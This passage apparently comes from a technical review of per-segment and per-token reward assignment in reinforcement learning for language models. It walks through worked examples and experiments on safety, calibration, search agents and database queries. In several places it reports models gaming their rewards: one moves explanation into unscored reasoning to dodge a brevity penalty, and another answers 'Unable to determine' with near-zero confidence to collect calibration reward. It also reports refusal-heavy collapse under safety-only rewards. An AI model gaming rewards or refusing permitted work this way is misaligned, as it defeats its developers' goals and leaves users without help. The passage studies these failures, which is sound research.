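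They prove that the update need not be the gradient of any function, using an example with two choices. The agent reaches the second choice only if it picks the right option in the first, and only the second choice earns a reward. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the odds of the right option at each choice through the logistic function $\sigma$. With a discount factor of zero, the average updates to the two parameters are

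$$F_1 = 0, \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are not the two components of a gradient, because the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ is zero and the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is positive. In a gradient, these derivatives would be equal. This matters for stability because small, exact steps along a gradient always raise one fixed function, so they can't return to their starting point. Updates that don't follow a gradient lack this guarantee and could cycle, as the updates to a model and a Lagrange multiplier can.

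Shared parameters can cause a worse problem. In another example from the same paper, an agent has only one parameter, so it must choose between options A and B with the same odds every time. At the first choice, A earns 1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and B earns 2, but A then leads to a reward of 100 and B to a reward of −100. If each choice is credited only with its immediate reward, the second choice pushes the agent towards B twice as hard as the first pushes it towards A. Exact updates therefore lead the agent to always choose B, which earns −99 in total, whereas always choosing A would earn 99. Always choosing B also gives the lowest possible reward at the first choice.

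This example is extreme, because language models have billions of parameters and can usually behave differently in their reasoning and their answers. Kim and Kumar still expected some oscillation, and averaged the weights of four independent runs to reduce it.

A biased update can be the better choice if it is much less noisy. Spooner and colleagues trained a policy to control nine traffic lights and credited each light only with delays on the streets next to it, ignoring its effect on traffic further away. The policy learned faster than one trained on delays across the whole network and ended up performing better. In a larger network of twelve intersections, performance got steadily worse as the researchers credited each light with rewards from further away.

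But a traffic light's influence fades with distance, while reasoning often serves only to influence the answer. The traffic result therefore transfers best to segments that have little influence on each other.

There is also a middle way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a method called MT-GRPO, for agents that use tools over several turns. Early turns get credit for their own reward, such as the quality of a search, and for part of the final outcome. For reasoning and an answer, this would mean giving the reasoning tokens the advantage

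$$A_z = A_1 + \lambda A_2$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the advantages for the two rewards. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives own-reward credit and setting it to 1 gives reward-to-go. The developer has one more number to tune, but can choose how much of the answer's success to trace back to the reasoning.

### Opposite signals in one response

The four responses whose summed rewards nearly cancelled show the difference in practice. These are their advantages after normalizing each reward separately:

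| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Sum | Reasoning plus half of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | −1.26 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.48 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.29 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −1.34 | 1.45 | 0.11 | −0.62 |

Under the full sum, every token in the first response gets 0.08, so the response has almost no effect on training. Under own-reward credit, its reasoning tokens get 1.34 and its answer tokens get −1.26, so the update makes its reasoning, the best in the group, more likely and its answer, the worst in the group, less likely. For the fourth response, the update makes the reasoning less likely and the answer more likely.

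Reward-to-go gives the answer tokens the same advantages as own-reward credit, but it still gives the reasoning tokens the sum, in which the scores nearly cancel. Whether that is a fault depends on why they cancelled. If the first response's reasoning caused its weak answer, then under the developer's own objective that reasoning is worth little more than the reasoning in the other responses, and 0.08 is about right. If the weak answer was bad luck, the reasoning deserves more credit, and 1.34 is closer. A developer can't distinguish these cases from four responses with one answer each, but could by sampling several answers after each piece of reasoning and checking whether the average scores differ.

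Even with separate advantages, the model doesn't directly learn to combine the best reasoning with the best answer, because no response in the group had both. The update makes the fourth answer more likely after the fourth response's reasoning, while making that reasoning less likely. The model benefits only if what it learns about answering carries over to other reasoning. This seems plausible for a general trait such as a direct tone, but less so for an answer that depends on the details of the reasoning before it.

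### The baseline for later segments

The answer advantages in the table also don't account for the different reasoning behind the four answers, because they measure each answer against the group's average. If each answer scored exactly as expected given its reasoning, none would deserve credit or blame, but their advantages would still range from −1.26 to 1.45.

For the first segment there is no such problem, since every response starts from the same prompt. For segment $k$, the right comparison is with the average reward that the model would earn if it continued from the same earlier text:

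$$b_k = \mathbb{E}[r_k \mid x, X_{<k}]$$

where $X_{<k}$ is everything the model wrote before the segment. The direct way to estimate this is to stop at the boundary and sample many continuations. The method in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) compares continuations from the same state, and needs a new group of samples at every turn except the last. With 32 solutions to a problem and 32 confidence reports after each, that would be 1,024 reports per problem instead of 32.

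PPO avoids the extra samples by using its second network's predictions as the baseline. If the algorithm only subtracts a prediction from the actual reward, errors in the prediction don't change the average update. But PPO usually also replaces some later rewards with predictions to reduce noise, and then the network's errors bias the update, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* explains.

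In February 2026, Pavlenko and colleagues proposed a solution that needs less computation. Their general approach, blockwise advantage estimation, gives each block of text its own advantage. They prefer an outcome-conditioned baseline, which compares a segment only with others that followed a similar result. For confidence reports, the result is whether the solution was correct.

For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

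1. It samples a group of responses, usually 32, and uses tags in the text to split each one into segments.
2. It computes a reward for each segment. For every segment after the first, it also records an outcome $o$ of the earlier text, such as "correct" or "incorrect".
3. For the first segment, the baseline is the group's average reward. For a later segment, it is the average among responses with the same outcome:

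$$\hat b_k^{(i)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_{o}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}_{o}} r_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat A_k^{(i)} = r_k^{(i)} - \hat b_k^{(i)}$$

4. It applies each advantage only to the tokens in that segment, and averages over the segment's length.

Here $\mathcal{G}_o$ is the set of responses in the group with the same outcome as response $i$. Averaging in the last step keeps a long solution from outweighing a short confidence report. It is also a choice of weights, because it counts the two segments equally unless the developer specifies otherwise.

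Suppose a model solves a problem four times, and the reward for its confidence $q$ is $-(q - c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

| Solution | Confidence | Reward | Advantage, group average | Advantage, same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.265 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 0.7 | −0.09 | 0.185 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.365 | −0.14 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.085 | 0.14 |

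With the group average as the baseline, the update makes both reports after correct solutions more likely and both after wrong solutions less likely, so it mostly rewards the confidence report for the solution's success. With the outcome-conditioned baseline, the update favours higher confidence after a correct solution and lower confidence after a wrong one, as the developer wants.

To check the baseline's accuracy, the researchers took solutions to 100 problems and sampled 32 confidence reports after each solution to estimate directly what the baseline should be. The outcome-conditioned baseline was closer to this estimate than the batch or group average, for both correct and incorrect solutions.

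The baseline is an unbiased estimate of the right comparison if the outcome captures everything about the earlier text that affects the later segment's average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_k \mid x, X_{<k}] = \mathbb{E}[r_k \mid x, o]$$

This condition rarely holds exactly. A correct solution full of hesitation will probably lead to a less confident report than one without it. But failing the condition is less serious than it sounds, because a baseline that depends only on earlier text adds noise to the gradient without changing its average. The same is true of the group average, whose misleading signs in the table would cancel out over enough samples. The outcome-conditioned baseline reduces variance, but it doesn't fix the bias caused by the missing link from the answer's reward to the reasoning.

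### Rare outcomes

The algorithm is biased when one outcome is rare, because each response's reward is included in the average it is compared with. In a set of $n$ responses, this multiplies the expected update by $(n-1)/n$. The shrinkage is harmless in an ordinary group, where it affects every response equally, but with an outcome-conditioned baseline it affects rare outcomes most. If only one solution in the group is correct, the reward for its confidence report is its own baseline, so its advantage is zero.

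If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and the group has 32 responses, about a fifth of correct solutions will be the only correct one in their group. On average, correct solutions have about half the influence they should have on the confidence report, while wrong ones have about 97%. A model that couldn't tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones would settle on a confidence of about 2.6% instead of 5%.

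Excluding each response from its own average would fix the shrinkage, except when a response has no others to compare it with. Pavlenko and colleagues suggest using larger groups, or moving the baseline partway towards the group average when an outcome is rare. They avoid dividing by the standard deviation, which would make small sets worse by magnifying tiny differences in score.

Safety training could easily run into this problem. If the outcome is whether the reasoning contains a dangerous mistake, a fairly safe model will produce few such mistakes in each group, and the developer cares most about how the model recovers from them. Defining outcomes more finely makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer examples in each set.

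### Where the separation breaks down

Own-reward credit does worst when the early text largely determines whether the later text succeeds. If a model chooses the wrong method in its reasoning, any answer that follows will be wrong, and the penalty falls on the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens that caused the error. A good baseline removes this penalty, but then the model learns nothing from the failure. The developer can add the answer's correctness to the reasoning reward, which restores reward-to-go for that objective while keeping others, such as tone, separate.

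The method also needs clear boundaries between the parts of a response. Tags work well for a solution followed by a confidence report, but less well for a chatbot that mixes warnings, explanations and instructions in the same paragraph. A model can also exploit the boundary. If a reward for brevity applies only to the final answer, the model could move most of its explanation into the reasoning, where length does not reduce the reward.

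*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that doesn't need boundaries. One test trains a model to write database queries, with separate rewards for the format, for whether the query runs and for whether it returns the right result. Each reward comes from a program that has information such as an error message or a reference query. After the model writes a response, the method feeds it back through the model with all the programs' information added to the prompt, then again with one program's information left out. The method treats a token as relevant to that program's reward if the model's next-token probabilities at that point differ between the two passes. In one example, the query referred to a nonexistent table, "telefone", and the error message changed the model's predictions mostly at that word.

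If $q_t$ is the difference at token $t$ and $\bar q$ is its average over the response, the method multiplies the reward's advantage at that token by

$$w_t = (1 - \beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a token with four times the average relevance gets a weight of 2.5 and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. The weights average to 1, so the response as a whole receives the same credit as it would without them. GDPO, which also normalizes each reward separately, gives every token a weight of 1.

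Over six sets of database questions, the new method averaged 68.6% accuracy on a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.3% for GDPO, and 73.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 71.6%. The standard deviation between runs was also lower, at 0.15 points compared with 1.66 on the smaller model and 0.19 compared with 0.27 on the larger one. This is some evidence that directing rewards to the right tokens makes training steadier. We can learn little from it about conflicting objectives, because a query that returns the right result also runs, and no reward gives the model a reason to do badly on another.

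The method also shares a weakness with own-reward credit. An early sentence may have led the model to the wrong table, but if the error message doesn't change the predictions at that sentence, most of the penalty will fall on the table's name.

Neither method can separate objectives that apply to the same tokens. If both scores in the four-response example had measured the answer, one for helpfulness and the other for safety, the answer tokens in the first response would have received both 1.34 and −1.26. Their combined advantage would have been 0.08, the same as under the full sum.

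## Experiments that separate the rewards within a response

In June 2026, Kim and Kumar published the most direct test so far of segment-level rewards on opposed objectives. They rewarded a small model for unsafe reasoning and for safe answers, and concluded that process rewards were crucial for stable training. Their results favour separating the two rewards, but Kim and Kumar changed something else at the same time, and experiments on other objectives suggest a more modest benefit.

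### Why reward unsafe reasoning

The rationale for rewarding unsafe reasoning is that a model can tell a harmless request from a harmful one only if it considers what the harmful interpretation would involve. Kim and Kumar compare this to mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover.

Kim and Kumar first checked whether existing models do anything similar. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open-weight reasoning models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, and scored the reasoning and the answers separately. The reasoning usually stayed safe throughout, which means the models rarely explored a harmful reading. When they did, they tended not to recover, and the answer was unsafe as well. Kim and Kumar call such reasoning a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made.

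*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) supports this with a different method, a classifier trained on the models' internal state at the first token. Before any visible reasoning, the classifier predicted with about 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would refuse. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. This suggests that reasoning seldom changes a model's decision on difficult prompts, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, since the right decision on many prompts is obvious from the start.

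### Three ways of applying the same rewards

For a harmful prompt, let $z$ be the reasoning and $y$ the answer. OpenAI's Moderation API scores a text from 0 to 1 on several categories of harm, and $M$ is the highest of those scores. The two rewards are

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

With the cap of 0.3, the model gains nothing from reasoning that is more than mildly unsafe. On harmless prompts, the whole response instead gets a single helpfulness reward, which is the average of a general reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's judgment of whether the model refused.

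The starting model has 1.5 billion parameters and comes from TARS, an earlier project on safety reasoning described in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025). Kim and Kumar used the version from before reinforcement learning because it explored more. Half of their training prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and about a tenth of the harmless ones were borderline prompts from OR-Bench. They trained with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL coefficient of 0.001. A small entropy bonus encouraged varied output, and for the first 200 steps it was five times larger on answers to harmful prompts.

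They tried three versions of the training:

- The summed version gave every token $r_h + r_s$.
- The filtered version used the same sum but skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score.
- The segment-level version gave the reasoning tokens an advantage based on $r_h$ and the answer tokens an advantage based on $r_s$, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each. It skipped responses whose answer advantage was zero.

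| Version | Unsafe reasoning on harmful prompts | Answer safety | Helpfulness on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Kept rising | High | Fell |
| Summed, filtered | Fell | High | Fell |
| Segment-level | Rose moderately | High | Held up |

All three versions learned to give safe answers. With the plain sum, answer safety reached its ceiling early, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. With the filter, which Kim and Kumar added to slow this down, the reasoning became safer over time, the opposite of what $r_h$ rewards. Only the segment-level version learned both behaviors.

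### What the filter may have done

The segment-level version had a different filter as well as different credit assignment, so the comparison doesn't isolate either. An example helps to separate their effects. Suppose seven of eight responses have a reasoning reward of 0.1 and an answer reward of 1, and the eighth has unsafe reasoning that earns 0.3 and an unsafe answer that earns 0.2. These are the advantages:

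| Version | Seven safe responses | Eighth response, reasoning | Eighth response, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.38 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Summed, filtered | Skipped | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Segment-level | −0.38 for reasoning, 0.38 for answers | 2.65 | −2.65 |

The eighth response has the highest reasoning reward, but both summed versions make its reasoning much less likely because the answer's score dominates the sum. Segment-level credit gives its reasoning and its answer opposite signs, as intended.

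If all eight answers are perfectly safe, the only differences in the sum come from the reasoning, and GRPO scales them up to full-size advantages however small they are. This happens in more groups as the answers become safer, which would explain why the plain sum pushed the reasoning further and further. The cap doesn't pull the model back once it has gone past 0.3. The first filter skips these groups, leaving mostly groups like the one in the table, where unsafe reasoning goes with an unsafe answer. That would explain why the reasoning became safer.

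Segment-level credit wouldn't stop the runaway by itself, since the reasoning advantages in an all-safe group would be just as large. But the new filter skips such a group because its answer advantages are all zero. Separating the rewards probably kept unsafe reasoning from disappearing, and the filter probably kept it from growing out of control. Training a segment-level model without the filter would have tested this, but Kim and Kumar didn't do so.

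### How much the separation helped

Kim and Kumar measured a final model's safety as the share of harmful requests it handled safely, including ones designed to defeat its training. They measured compliance as the share of harmless but alarming requests it didn't refuse. The combined score is the quadratic mean of the two, $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of whether a model still gives a safe answer after its reasoning has turned unsafe.

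| Training | Combined score | Recovery, ClearHarm prompts | Recovery, Fortress prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Summed | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Segment-level | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

The quadratic mean is a slightly odd choice. A model that refuses everything would score 0.71, the same as one that gets 71% on both measures. The choice makes little difference at these levels, though, and an ordinary average would rank the three methods the same way.

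Segment-level training scored best on all three measures, and its combined score also beat the 0.909 of the 7-billion-parameter TARS model. But the summed version did better than its training curves suggested. It beat the answer-only version on all three measures and achieved almost half of the total improvement in the combined score. The paper doesn't specify whether the summed version used the filter. Either way, adding the reasoning reward helped about as much as assigning it to the right segment, so "crucial" seems too strong for the effect on the final model.

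It is also hard to know how reliable the gap of 0.020 is. To limit oscillation, Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four runs for every method, including the baselines. This makes the comparison fair but leaves one final model per method, and the appendices give no results for the individual runs.

Those results would have been direct evidence about stability. If four segment-level runs had scored between 0.92 and 0.93 and four summed runs between 0.85 and 0.92, the case for segment-level rewards would be strong. If both had varied by several hundredths, the gap could be luck. Averaging the weights also removes some of the oscillation that the experiment could have measured.

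The conflict is unusual because the researchers designed the two rewards to be as opposed as possible and easy to separate. Apart from the cap, the rewards are the same harm score with opposite signs, applied to different parts of the response. The ordinary conflict between helpfulness and safety does not divide between parts of the response in this way, because the helpfulness reward applies to whole responses to harmless prompts. Better reasoning can ease that conflict only indirectly.

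Both versions use only two scores per response, so the experiment does not test more frequent feedback, such as a separate score for each reasoning step.

The model doesn't seem to have earned the reasoning reward by inserting unrelated harmful text. A judge model rated its reasoning about as relevant to the prompt as that of the TARS model (0.866 and 0.832 on harmful prompts), and a judge could also match the reasoning to the right prompt from a list of ten. A developer would probably still have to hide this reasoning from users, since the training deliberately makes it less safe.

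### Accuracy and confidence

Pavlenko and colleagues studied a conflict that arises more naturally, between solving mathematics problems correctly and reporting accurate confidence in the solutions.

As the earlier calculation showed, adding a logarithmic confidence reward to the correctness reward can make failure score higher than occasional success. In the paper's example, a model trained this way was asked for the smallest possible sum of two positive integers that satisfy an equation. It wrote that it didn't recognize the equation, answered "Unable to determine", and reported a confidence of 0.001. The response was useless, but its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, so it received a confidence reward of $\log 0.999$, or about −0.001, when the maximum is zero.

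The researchers saw no sign of the collapse when they used the same logarithmic reward with blockwise credit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69.7% accuracy on the MATH500 test after 512 training steps and 76.7% after 1,024.

However, a different single reward avoids it too. A method called RLCR uses

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the reported confidence. If the model is right with probability $p$ and honestly reports $q = p$, the squared penalty averages $p(1-p)$, so the average total is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This always rises with $p$, so getting better at mathematics always pays. The logarithmic version instead falls with $p$ until the model is right about 27% of the time. Giving correctness five times the weight would shrink that range to below 0.7%. The collapse therefore depended on the formula as well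 as on the decision to add the rewards.

The table compares RLCR with two versions of blockwise credit, which use the squared penalty as a separate reward for the confidence report. The two versions differ only in their baseline, either the group's average or the average for the same outcome. Each cell gives accuracy and then calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

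| Model and test | RLCR | Blockwise, group average | Blockwise, same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct, MATH500 | 68.7%, 0.059 | 66.4%, 0.069 | 67.9%, 0.030 |
| 7B Base, MATH500 | 75.0%, 0.043 | 72.7%, 0.020 | 75.1%, 0.032 |
| 7B Base, GSM8K | 88.9%, 0.037 | 87.8%, 0.030 | 89.7%, 0.039 |
| 7B Instruct, MATH500 | 78.6%, 0.031 | 76.6%, 0.032 | 77.3%, 0.040 |
| 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 89.8%, 0.032 | 82.4%, 0.125 | 89.1%, 0.032 |

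Blockwise credit with the better baseline performed about as well as RLCR. It was clearly better calibrated on the smallest model and slightly less accurate on two of the three models. With the group average as the baseline, it was less accurate than RLCR in every row and did very badly in the last. Separating the rewards can therefore be worse than adding them if the separate advantages are poorly estimated.

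The paper reports standard errors of about half a point for the larger models' accuracy on MATH500, but these reflect only the sampling of test responses, and another training run could differ by more. The advantage of blockwise credit here is mainly convenience, because a developer doesn't have to find a formula that stays safe when added to the correctness reward.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger benefit with a method that also applies one reward to the reasoning and another to the confidence report. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as when trained with GRPO for correctness, and 4.3% more accurate than when trained with RLCR. Its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. But the method also trains the model to predict a different target, which uses both the correctness of each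 solution and the share of correct solutions in its group. The share is less noisy, and using it may account for some of the gain over RLCR.

They also offer a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is over-confident. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so making correct solutions more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, although the same update raises it.

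Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and reports 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.84, which is 0.44 too high. If it becomes right 50% of the time and reports confidence as before, the average rises to 0.85, which is 0.35 too high, so accuracy and calibration have both improved. RLCR's lower accuracy in these experiments needs some other explanation, such as noise from the confidence score in the solution's advantage.

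### The same rewards on different tokens

The cleanest test of where to apply rewards comes from Zhai and colleagues. Their token-relevance method, which was more accurate and steadier than GDPO on database queries, starts from exactly the same advantages and only redistributes them within the response. They also tried it on instructions with five to thirteen constraints, each with its own reward, and on calls to external tools. These are average scores, with the standard deviation over random seeds:

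| Task and model | GDPO | Token relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |
| Tool calls, Non-Live tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.30 ± 1.69 | 80.05 ± 1.00 |
| Tool calls, Live tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.05 ± 2.40 | 68.66 ± 0.92 |

The gains are around one point, but the spread is smaller in every row. A standard deviation from a few runs is a rough estimate, so no single row is strong evidence. The consistency across tasks is more persuasive, and it is better evidence of steadier training than anything in the over-refusal experiment. On database queries, however, the spread on the 7-billion-parameter model was the same for both methods, 0.35 points, when the researchers combined each with a rule for adjusting the reward weights.

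The biggest improvement in instruction following was on IFBench, which tests types of constraint that weren't used in training. Qwen2.5-7B satisfied all of a prompt's constraints 38.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% under GDPO. But meeting one constraint seldom requires breaking another, so these results provide little evidence about opposing objectives.

### Rewards for search queries

A search agent is a language model that can look things up before it answers, so its work divides naturally into steps that a developer can score. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that such agents are more likely than ordinary models to answer harmful requests. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time without search and 29.1% with it. Training the agent solely on answering factual questions raised the rate to 32.4%. Harmful answers were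 especially common when the agent had issued an unsafe query.

The researchers therefore added a reward for each query to the reward for the final answer. A harmful final answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it is. Each of the first three queries scores 1 if safe and −3.5 if not, with a small discount for later queries. The training program multiplies the query scores by 0.01 and applies each at the end of its query. Factual questions have a separate reward for correct answers.

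This is a step-level reward, but it doesn't fully separate the objectives. The main experiments used PPO, which credits a query with later rewards as well as its own, so the final answer's score still affects the query.

The researchers removed parts of the reward to see what each one did. The table averages their results for the 7-billion-parameter model over three sets of harmful requests:

| Rewards for harmful requests | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Responses that used search |
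|---|---|---|---|
| None (factual questions only) | 52.0% | 2.56 | 68.0% |
| Safety | 1.2% | 1.61 | 6.2% |
| Safety and queries | 2.0% | 1.65 | 21.4% |
| Safety and helpfulness | 6.1% | 2.34 | 33.8% |
| All three | 1.4% | 2.50 | 11.7% |

A safety reward alone almost eliminated harmful answers, but the agent mostly gave unhelpful refusals. Adding a helpfulness reward brought back some harmful answers. Adding the query reward as well removed most of those and made the safe answers slightly more helpful, so it eased the conflict between safety and helpfulness on these tests. Accuracy on factual questions didn't fall.

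Without the helpfulness reward, however, the same query reward raised harmful answers from 1.2% to 2.0%, probably because the agent searched more often and used what it found. A local reward can therefore work against the overall goal if the final reward doesn't offset its side effects.

With all three rewards, part of the improvement came from searching less. The penalty for an unsafe query is 3.5 times the reward for a safe one, so searching raises the expected query reward only when the query has more than about a 78% chance of being safe. On harmful requests, an agent may score higher by not searching at all.

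The experiment also doesn't show that the queries were the right place for these scores. The researchers didn't try adding the same scores to the final reward, so the benefit could come from the extra information about query safety rather than from where the scores were placed. The penalty for an unsafe query is only 0.035, while the final scores range from −1.5 to 4. Even so, several weights all gave safer and more helpful answers than a weight of zero. PPO may respond to such a small penalty because it arrives right at the query, before the randomness of the rest of the response.

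There is little sign that the query reward made results steadier. Accuracy on factual questions became more variable as the reward's weight grew, and the researchers suggest that too large a weight could make it unstable. Training was also less stable with GRPO than with PPO, so they used a stronger KL penalty and a smaller safety reward for GRPO. Even so, the final GRPO model was slightly safer than the PPO model.

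### Sentences and reasoning steps

Scoring parts of a response for different faults predates GRPO. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with PPO.

In one, they trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. If $T$ is the toxicity score of the text so far, the reward for sentence $j$ was

$$T(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - T(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

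When we add up the sentence rewards, everything cancels except the first and last scores, so the total equals a whole-response reward of $1 - T$, apart from a constant. Only the timing of the reward differs, so the comparison isolates the effect of more frequent feedback. Averaged over three runs, the toxicity score was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with a single reward, and the text was more fluent with sentence rewards. The result is little evidence about conflict, because there was only one objective besides staying close to the original model.

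The other experiment had three objectives. A model answered questions from reference passages, and separate reward models checked each clause for relevance, each sentence for factual errors and the whole response for missing information. In 30.5% of cases, human judges preferred its responses to those of a model trained on overall preferences, and in 24.5% they preferred the other model's. The two models were also trained on different kinds of human feedback, so the placement of the rewards was not the only difference between them.

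The objectives still competed during training. Relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness did the reverse. Reducing the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 tokens and made answers more factual and complete but less relevant. PPO credited each token with the sum of all later rewards, so the weights still determined the trade-off.

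*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents MAHALO, a system that gives a model a separate output layer for each objective and trains it with direct preference optimization instead of policy-gradient reinforcement learning. Step-level reward models help label the training data and can also choose between possible next steps when the model answers.

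On examples where helpfulness and honesty conflicted, pooling all the preferences into one objective lowered helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.340 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.073. MAHALO, which uses separate output layers, scored 0.612 for helpfulness and 0.353 for honesty. An older method that weights the objectives scored 0.613 and 0.339, so the separate layers added little here. Choosing steps by their accuracy scores raised accuracy on mathematics from 68.5% to 76.3% but lowered the engagement score from 0.513 to 0.472, so step-level scores for one objective don't protect another.

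### The experiments side by side

The table lists the comparison in each study that bears most directly on step-level or segment-level rewards.

| Study | Objectives | Where the rewards apply | Compared with | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kumar | Unsafe exploration, safe answers | Reasoning and answer | Summed reward | Combined score 0.930, compared with 0.910 | Different filter; no spread between runs |
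| Pavlenko and colleagues | Accuracy, calibrated confidence | Solution and confidence report | Single combined reward | No collapse with logarithmic reward; about equal with squared penalty | Outcome depends on reward formula and baseline |
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, calibrated confidence | Reasoning and confidence report | RLCR | 4.3% more accurate | Different confidence target |
| Zhai and colleagues | Several checkable requirements | Relevant tokens | GDPO | Slightly higher scores, usually less spread | Little conflict between rewards |
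| Zhan and colleagues | Safety, helpfulness, factual accuracy | Search queries and final answer | No query reward | Harmful answers 1.4%, compared with 6.1% | Query scores add new information |
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Low toxicity | Each sentence | One reward per response | Toxicity 0.081, compared with 0.130 | No second objective |
| Wu and colleagues, questions | Relevance, facts, completeness | Clauses, sentences and whole response | Overall preference reward | Preferred in 30.5% of cases, dispreferred in 24.5% | Different human feedback |
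| Shen and colleagues | Helpfulness, honesty | Separate output layers | Weighted objectives | About equal | Preference training, not policy-gradient reinforcement learning |

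## Mode collapse when objectives compete

Most of these experiments report average scores, which can stay high while a model's responses become nearly identical. A model trained for safety and helpfulness might give every answer in the same form, or refuse everything. It might also produce varied text while failing at one of the two objectives. These failures have different causes, and detecting them requires different measurements.

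| What goes wrong | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers become less varied | The model solves every geometry problem with coordinates | Success within many attempts, number of distinct methods |
| One useless response takes over | The model refuses every request | Refusal rate on harmless prompts, response length |
| Training neglects one objective | Answers stay varied and safe but become less helpful | A separate score for each objective |

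When Kim and Kumar trained on summed rewards, answers stayed safe while helpfulness fell. This is neglect of one objective rather than mode collapse in the strict sense, and a measure of diversity won't detect it. Their training curves don't include entropy or the number of distinct responses, so they provide no direct evidence about diversity.

### Measuring diversity

Entropy is the easiest measure to record, but it falls both when a model stops making mistakes and when it loses good alternatives. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two. If $Y$ is the response, $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the chance of success, then

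$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid R=1) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid R=0)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using each of two methods equally often, and spreads its failures evenly over eight wrong answers. If we count each method as one response, the entropy is 2.08 nats. Uncertainty about success contributes 0.69, the choice of method 0.35 and the variety of mistakes 1.04. If training removes the mistakes and keeps both methods equally likely, entropy falls to 0.69 even though the model has lost nothing useful.

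Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms, including GRPO, on mathematics problems. Wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones in all twelve final models. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems. The study used one run per setting, so the exact ranking of the algorithms means little, but low entropy clearly doesn't imply low accuracy.

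A more direct approach is to sort correct solutions by method and compute the effective number of methods, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the methods' shares. Two equally common methods count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. Yu and colleagues found that this number fell to some degree in every trained model for which they could report it.

Another common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 30% to 50%, while its pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Pass@k can miss a loss of diversity, though, because a model that always uses the same correct method scores perfectly.

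### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

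$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

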